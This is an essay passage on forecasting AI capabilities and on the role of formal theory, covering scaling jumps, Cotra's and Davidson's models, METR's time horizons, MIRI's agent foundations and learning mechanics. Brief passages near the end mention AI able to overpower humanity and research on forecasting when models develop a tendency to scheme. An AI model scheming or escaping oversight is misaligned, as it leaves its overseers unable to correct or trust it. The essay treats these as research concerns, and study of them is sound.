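In the Pythia language models, predictions of most tokens improved gradually over several model sizes, and only some improved in a single jump. Each size was trained only once, so even those jumps might have been chance. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything a network learns comes in discrete pieces. They also found that the average loss comes mostly from tokens the models predict badly, so it is a poor guide to what the models already do well.

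Scoring can create jumps too. If a task has 20 steps and a model gets each one right 80% of the time, it finishes about 1% of attempts. At 95% per step, it finishes 36%. Someone who saw only the final scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly. In principle, forecasters can predict this kind of jump from the success rate on each step, but only if someone has already identified the steps and measured them.

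Average performance over many tasks is easier to forecast than individual abilities. Huang and colleagues found a nearly straight line between compression and ability, but they used average scores, which smooth out jumps in individual abilities as the loss does. Michaud and colleagues suggest forecasting a particular ability by estimating how often it would help predict the training text. That might work for arithmetic, but it is hard to see how anyone would count the uses of a skill like managing a long project. The loss also does not measure what later training with rewards adds.

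### Equations for the pace of progress

Forecasters who wanted dates had to add their own assumptions about how resources turn into abilities. Solomonoff made an early attempt in *The Time Scale of Artificial Intelligence* (1985). In simplified form, he assumed that

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = a\,x, \qquad \frac{d \ln x}{dt} = b\,C$$

where $C$ is the effective size of the computer science community, counting machines that can do research, $x$ is how much research capacity a dollar buys, $a$ is yearly spending on such machines, and $b$ is a constant. With a community of fixed size, $x$ grows exponentially, much as computing power per dollar had. Once machines join the community, they speed up the research that makes further machines cheaper. If the first doubling takes four years, the next two, and the next one, infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. Solomonoff called the end of this process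 the "infinity point", and accepted that the equations would stop being valid before then.

Solomonoff's equations don't give a date for the first machine researchers, so they could not have forecast the progress of the past decade. By late 2026, AI was writing most of the code at the leading labs and doing a growing share of their research, so the feedback loop he described has at least partly begun. His timetable assumes that each improvement is no harder to find than the last, which no result has yet shown.

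Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020) did give dates. Cotra defined transformative AI as software with an effect on the world comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, and assumed that it becomes affordable when

$$S(t)\,H(t)\,A(t) \ge R$$

Here $S$ is the money available for one training run, $H$ is how many operations a dollar buys, $A$ is the efficiency of algorithms relative to 2020, and $R$ is the number of operations needed with 2020 algorithms. $S$, $H$ and $A$ can be extrapolated from trends, but $R$ is a guess, which Cotra based on biology. If a brain performs about $10^{15}$ operations per second, it performs about $10^{24}$ by the age of 30. All the brains in our evolutionary history may have performed about $10^{41}$. Cotra put most of the weight on estimates between these extremes, several of which used scaling laws to calculate how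 much data a network comparable to a brain would need.

Cotra's median forecast for transformative AI was originally around 2050, and Cotra moved it to about 2040 in 2022. The original date now looks late, given how much skilled work AI already does. But transformative AI in Cotra's sense has not clearly arrived, and the original forecast gave some probability to nearly every decade of this century, so events up to 2026 do not refute it. The plausible values of $R$ differ by a factor of $10^{17}$, so the forecast depends mainly on how the forecaster weights them.

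Tom Davidson built on this work in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In Davidson's model, AI can automate more tasks as effective computation (physical computation multiplied by the efficiency of algorithms) increases, and some of those tasks are in AI research. Unlike Solomonoff, Davidson allowed for ideas becoming harder to find. Suppose, as a simplification, that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, and that efficiency is proportional to $Q^r$, where $Q$ is the total research done so far. Then

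$$\frac{dQ}{dt} \propto Q^r$$

If $r$ is above 1, progress keeps accelerating toward an infinity point like Solomonoff's. If it is below 1, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. The full model also includes human researchers, the supply of chips, and tasks that AI cannot yet do, which limit progress on the rest.

Davidson's median forecast was about three years between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, and AI that could automate all of it. It is too early to judge the forecast. AI's role in research is growing, as the model assumes, but it is hard to say whether AI has reached the 20% mark, and if so when, because companies can take years to adopt tools that already work.

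The most successful forecast of abilities so far has the least theory behind it. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at the research organization METR (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and had AI models attempt the same ones. For each model they fitted

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(k\,(\log h - \log t)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is an S-shaped function, $t$ is how long the task takes a person, $k$ sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and stood at about an hour in early 2025. Kwa and colleagues noted that recent progress might be faster.

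A horizon of one hour that doubles every seven months reaches eight hours by December 2026, or about 38 hours if it doubles every four months. By then, leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so the original trend held or was too slow. Extrapolating it would have worked better than relying on Cotra's median or waiting for a theory of scaling exponents. But a success rate of one half is too low for many jobs, and the tasks were tidier than most real work, with clear goals and automatic scoring. The fit also doesn't explain why the horizon doubles, so it can't be used to predict when the doubling will speed up or stop.

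## What is formal work for, if not for prediction?

METR's forecast worked without a theory behind it, and most of machine learning works the same way. In December 2017, two well-known researchers argued publicly about whether that was a problem. While accepting an award at NIPS, the field's main conference, Ali Rahimi of Google said, "Machine learning has become alchemy" (Synced, 2017). Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) explains his complaint that researchers kept adding tricks that worked well but that they barely understood, much as alchemists made useful discoveries without chemistry.

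Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he replied that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as telescopes came before the theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He also thought that insisting on theory had done harm. For over ten years, most machine learning researchers had ignored neural networks because nobody could guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks often worked. He compared this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight after dropping them somewhere else.

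LeCun was right that a missing guarantee is poor evidence that a method will fail. The textbook warning against fitting the training data perfectly rested on that mistaken inference. But his steam engine example also shows the value of theory, and Simon and colleagues use it for that purpose, because thermodynamics went on to explain much more than engines. LeCun agreed that the field needed better theory, and objected mainly to condemning practice for getting ahead of it.

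### Trying to remove confusion

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, thought that building an AI smarter than people could be fatal if practice got ahead of theory. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (Bourgon, 2024) recounts that Eliezer Yudkowsky and two others founded MIRI in 2000 to build such an AI as fast as possible, because they expected greater intelligence to bring greater morality. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to the problem of giving AI good goals. From 2013 its main focus was a mathematical program called agent foundations.

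Much of the program concerned "embedded agency". AIXI stands outside its environment, like someone playing a video game, and has unlimited time to think. A real agent is part of the world, is much smaller than it, and sometimes has to reason about itself. *2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) lists these features among the things MIRI wanted to describe formally.

In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction to handle uncertainty about mathematics. An ideal Bayesian gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start, as if it had already worked out every proof. They instead treated probabilities as prices in a market, where a share in a statement pays \$1 if the statement is true. They required that no trader using a reasonably fast strategy could make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. Suppose shares in "this digit of π is a 7" kept selling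 for 20 cents, for distant digits that no fast method can predict. A trader could profit by selling these shares again and again, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. An algorithm can meet this requirement, but it is far too slow to use.

Other work used Löb's theorem, a result in logic from the 1950s. Let $\vdash$ mean that a formal system proves what follows, and let $\Box P$ mean that the system can prove $P$. Then

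$$\text{if } \vdash (\Box P \to P), \text{ then } \vdash P$$

By Löb's theorem, a formal system can prove "if $P$ is provable in this system, then $P$ is true" only when it can already prove $P$. This causes trouble for an AI that is building a successor. Suppose the successor will act only after proving that the action is safe, and the AI tries to prove, before switching it on, that everything the successor can prove is true. If both use the same formal system, and the AI could prove this for every statement, then the system would prove every statement, including the false ones. MIRI called this the Löbian obstacle.

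Löb's theorem can also help agents cooperate. Suppose two programs can read each other's code and must each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. Each cooperates if it can prove that the other will. Let $P$ be "both cooperate". If $P$ is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so both do. The proof system can itself prove this implication, $\Box P \to P$, so by Löb's theorem it can prove $P$. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) announced a version by Andrew Critch for programs with limited computing resources.

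Language models don't choose their actions by searching for formal proofs, so neither result predicts what they will do. MIRI was instead aiming for what Soares called "deconfusion", which means becoming able to think about a subject "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". Good mathematicians in 1700 were confused about infinity, but a student today can learn the concepts that cleared up the confusion. MIRI hoped to do the same for ideas such as optimization, so that future developers could see the problem clearly. Soares conceded that, for the time being, people would have to judge its progress mostly by abstract arguments, with few demonstrations.

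### Why MIRI changed course

In 2017 MIRI began a second program that involved more programming. One of its aims was to find a new basis for machine learning that would replace gradient descent and be easier to understand. MIRI kept the technical details private. In 2018, Soares wrote that nobody at MIRI expected this research to end soon. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), he wrote that the project had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

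In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities, though agent foundations research continued on a smaller scale. Bourgon gives two main reasons. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. The public and policymakers had also taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. One staff member argued that research was still MIRI's greatest strength in the longer run. The agent foundations team left at the end of June 2024, according to *MIRI updates*. Abram Demski, who had been on the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had eliminated the team.

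MIRI stopped because it thought the work was too slow, and it did not cite a false theorem or a failed experiment. This is compatible with a MIRI employee's comment, in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, that the team was "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency. But influence on those discussions is not evidence that the ideas describe real systems.

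### Can anyone correct an untested theory?

*Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* (Rice and Manheim, 2022) classifies the reasons people gave for MIRI's research. Rice and Manheim found no MIRI researcher who defended it as a way to predict the behavior of arbitrary AI systems, though John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, had that goal. Most defenders therefore need another use for formal work, and an answer to the objection that people can't correct a theory unless they test it in ways it could fail. MIRI did make forecasts that could fail, but those in its *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018) were about how much progress its own researchers would make that year.

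One use of formal work is to check whether an argument is valid. The power-seeking theorems, for example, made the assumptions behind an informal argument explicit, which allowed Thorstad to challenge them one at a time. Mathematicians can also correct such work without experiments, as when they disproved the conjecture about AIXI's eventual optimality. But checking a proof can't show whether its assumptions hold for trained systems. Turner's later doubts about the power-seeking theorems concerned what training produces, not the proofs.

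A formalism can also define a target, as Legg and Hutter tried to do for intelligence. For Rice and Manheim, the ambitious version is a theory of rationality precise enough to build a safe AI from scratch. Such a theory needs to cover only one system, while a theory for prediction has to cover whatever system people build. People can criticize a target if something nobody wants would meet it, as happens with universal intelligence when the reference computer is odd enough.

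A target is also not much use if nobody can build anything close to it. Daniel Dewey of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy raised this worry in 2017, noting that AIXI and Solomonoff induction did not seem to have been applicable to real AI systems. MIRI's private project probably came closest to testing whether its style of theory could lead to a working alternative, and MIRI's leaders judged that the project had failed. Outsiders could learn little from the failure because they could not see the details and Soares was unsure of the cause.

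Some theorists study AI systems that don't exist yet, so they can reasonably object to having their work judged by how well it predicts today's models. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares (2023) argues that an AI able to overpower humanity would be in a situation that no laboratory test can reproduce. You could make someone the pretend dictator of a town to see whether they abuse the role, but they would know that the townspeople could still stop them. A theory of how the AI thinks would therefore have to work on the first real attempt. Soares warns that even an excellent theory can fail when first applied in new conditions. Newtonian mechanics made accurate predictions for centuries, but anyone who used it to send a payload to a distant planet at close to the speed of light would miss.

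The Newton example is a good reason to worry about relying on tests of current systems, but an even better reason not to rely on a theory that has passed no tests. Newtonian mechanics also gave some warning of its limits, because its predictions were exact enough for astronomers to notice that Mercury's orbit was slightly off. A theory of agency that makes no measurable claims about existing systems can't give such a warning. In response to the essay's claim that AI "used to be a science", a commenter wrote that before there were capable systems to study, whether a theory counted as right depended mostly on the status of the person proposing it.

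### Assuming only that AI will be a neural network

The "sharp left turn" is Soares's name for a point at which AI becomes much more capable and the methods that had kept it safe stop working. Preparing for this requires assumptions about future systems. More assumptions make it easier to prove or measure something, but also make it more likely that one of them is wrong. *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn than Agent Foundations* argues that people who expect future AI to resemble the language models of 2023 assume too much, while agent foundations researchers assume too little, because they suppose only that it will be an agent of some kind. As a compromise, it recommends assuming that future AI will be a neural network and looking for general facts about how such networks learn.

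This assumption has held so far, and it lets researchers test theories now. The essay's best example is the skills theory of scaling, in which networks learn the most useful skills first. If that theory is right, a network is unlikely to discover a small, simple "core of intelligence" late in training, because it would have learned something so useful much earlier. Researchers have been able to check the theory against measured scaling exponents, and its trouble with them is a reason to be cautious about this conclusion.

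Another commenter objected that trained networks may build AI of a completely different kind. Good values would have to survive that change, and facts about gradient descent might not help. This is a serious limitation for anyone hoping for a permanent solution. But the first AI systems able to design such successors will still be trained networks, and people will need to know whether to trust them.

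### The case for learning mechanics

In April 2026, Simon and colleagues made the fullest case yet for a theory of this kind, which they call "learning mechanics". They want it to do for neural networks what mechanics does for moving objects. Their evidence that such a theory is emerging falls into five groups, each with a counterpart in physics.

| Evidence | Example from neural networks | Counterpart in physics |
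|---|---|---|
| Simple cases that theorists can solve exactly | Deep linear networks | The hydrogen atom |
| Limits that simplify the mathematics | Infinite width | Treating a gas as infinitely many particles |
| Simple laws found by experiment | Scaling laws, the edge of stability | Kepler's and Ohm's laws |
| Rules for choosing training settings | μP | The Reynolds number, which predicts whether a fluid's flow is turbulent |
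| Patterns shared by very different systems | Similar internal representations | Different materials behaving alike near a phase transition |

Several of the paper's 14 authors, including Arthur Jacot, Jeremy Cohen and Eric Michaud, helped produce the results it relies on, so they are not neutral judges. The evidence is also uneven. It includes pieces of a theory, namely exact solutions and rules for training settings, but scaling laws and shared representations are mostly observations that a theory still has to explain. These observations suggest that a simple explanation exists, but they aren't evidence that anyone will find it.

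The proposal's main strength is that it can be shown to be wrong. Simon and colleagues want every major claim to be tested with a simple, repeatable measurement, and they want the theory's limits stated explicitly. They call predicting scaling exponents in advance a decisive test for any theory of scaling, though no theory yet passes it reliably. They also describe a belief many theorists share, which they call the "Discretization Hypothesis". It holds that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, so being finite saves money but generally makes performance worse. Finding a general benefit of finite size that cannot be achieved in any other way would refute it.

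They also prefer average-case predictions to worst-case guarantees, such as the classical generalization bounds. Average-case predictions can be much closer to what actually happens, and they are easier to prove wrong.

Simon and colleagues also answer people who doubt that the project is possible or worthwhile. To the objection that decades of work have produced no theory, they reply that successful deep learning is fairly recent, that many more researchers now work on it, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. To the objection that large language models are too complicated to explain from first principles, they reply that doing so will take a long time, but that theories of small parts, such as rules for learning rates, are already useful. Other critics say that only a model's high-level behavior matters, or that the field needs a theory of data instead. Simon and colleagues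 reply that people will have to study high-level behavior and data as well. They compare their own approach to physics, research on the mechanisms inside trained networks to biology, and research on a model's goals and personality to psychology.

The hardest objection is that AI will understand itself before people understand it. Simon and colleagues think it more likely that human scientists will make the breakthroughs with AI's help, but this becomes harder to count on as AI does more of the research at leading labs. Their better reply is that people who want to oversee AI need a theory that people can understand, unless they are willing to let AI systems oversee one another.

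Soares raises a different problem, that understanding AI better would probably make it more powerful long before it made it safe. Learning mechanics is open to this objection because Simon and colleagues list better performance for the same amount of computation among its goals, and μP, its best practical success, mainly makes large models cheaper to train.

### Who supports formal work now

Through its Alignment Project, the UK's AI Security Institute supports theoretical research meant to make AI safer. In its research agenda *Learning Theory*, the institute asks for theories that could forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, so that developers could intervene during training. It criticizes most current explanations of how language models fail in unfamiliar situations as "post-hoc stories" rather than quantitative theories that could have predicted the failures.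 It also asks for guarantees about agents that can run on real hardware, instead of proofs about stand-ins such as Solomonoff's predictor.

The agenda overlaps much with learning mechanics, but the two differ over worst cases. If a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a billion, its average behavior is excellent, but an attacker needs to find only one such prompt. UK AISI therefore wants some theorists to work on limiting the harm from rare failures, including those an adversary causes deliberately.

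The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded in 2021, has worked on a similar problem. Its researchers look for ways to estimate a network's behavior from its parameters, including how often it will do something too rare to show up in tests on random inputs.
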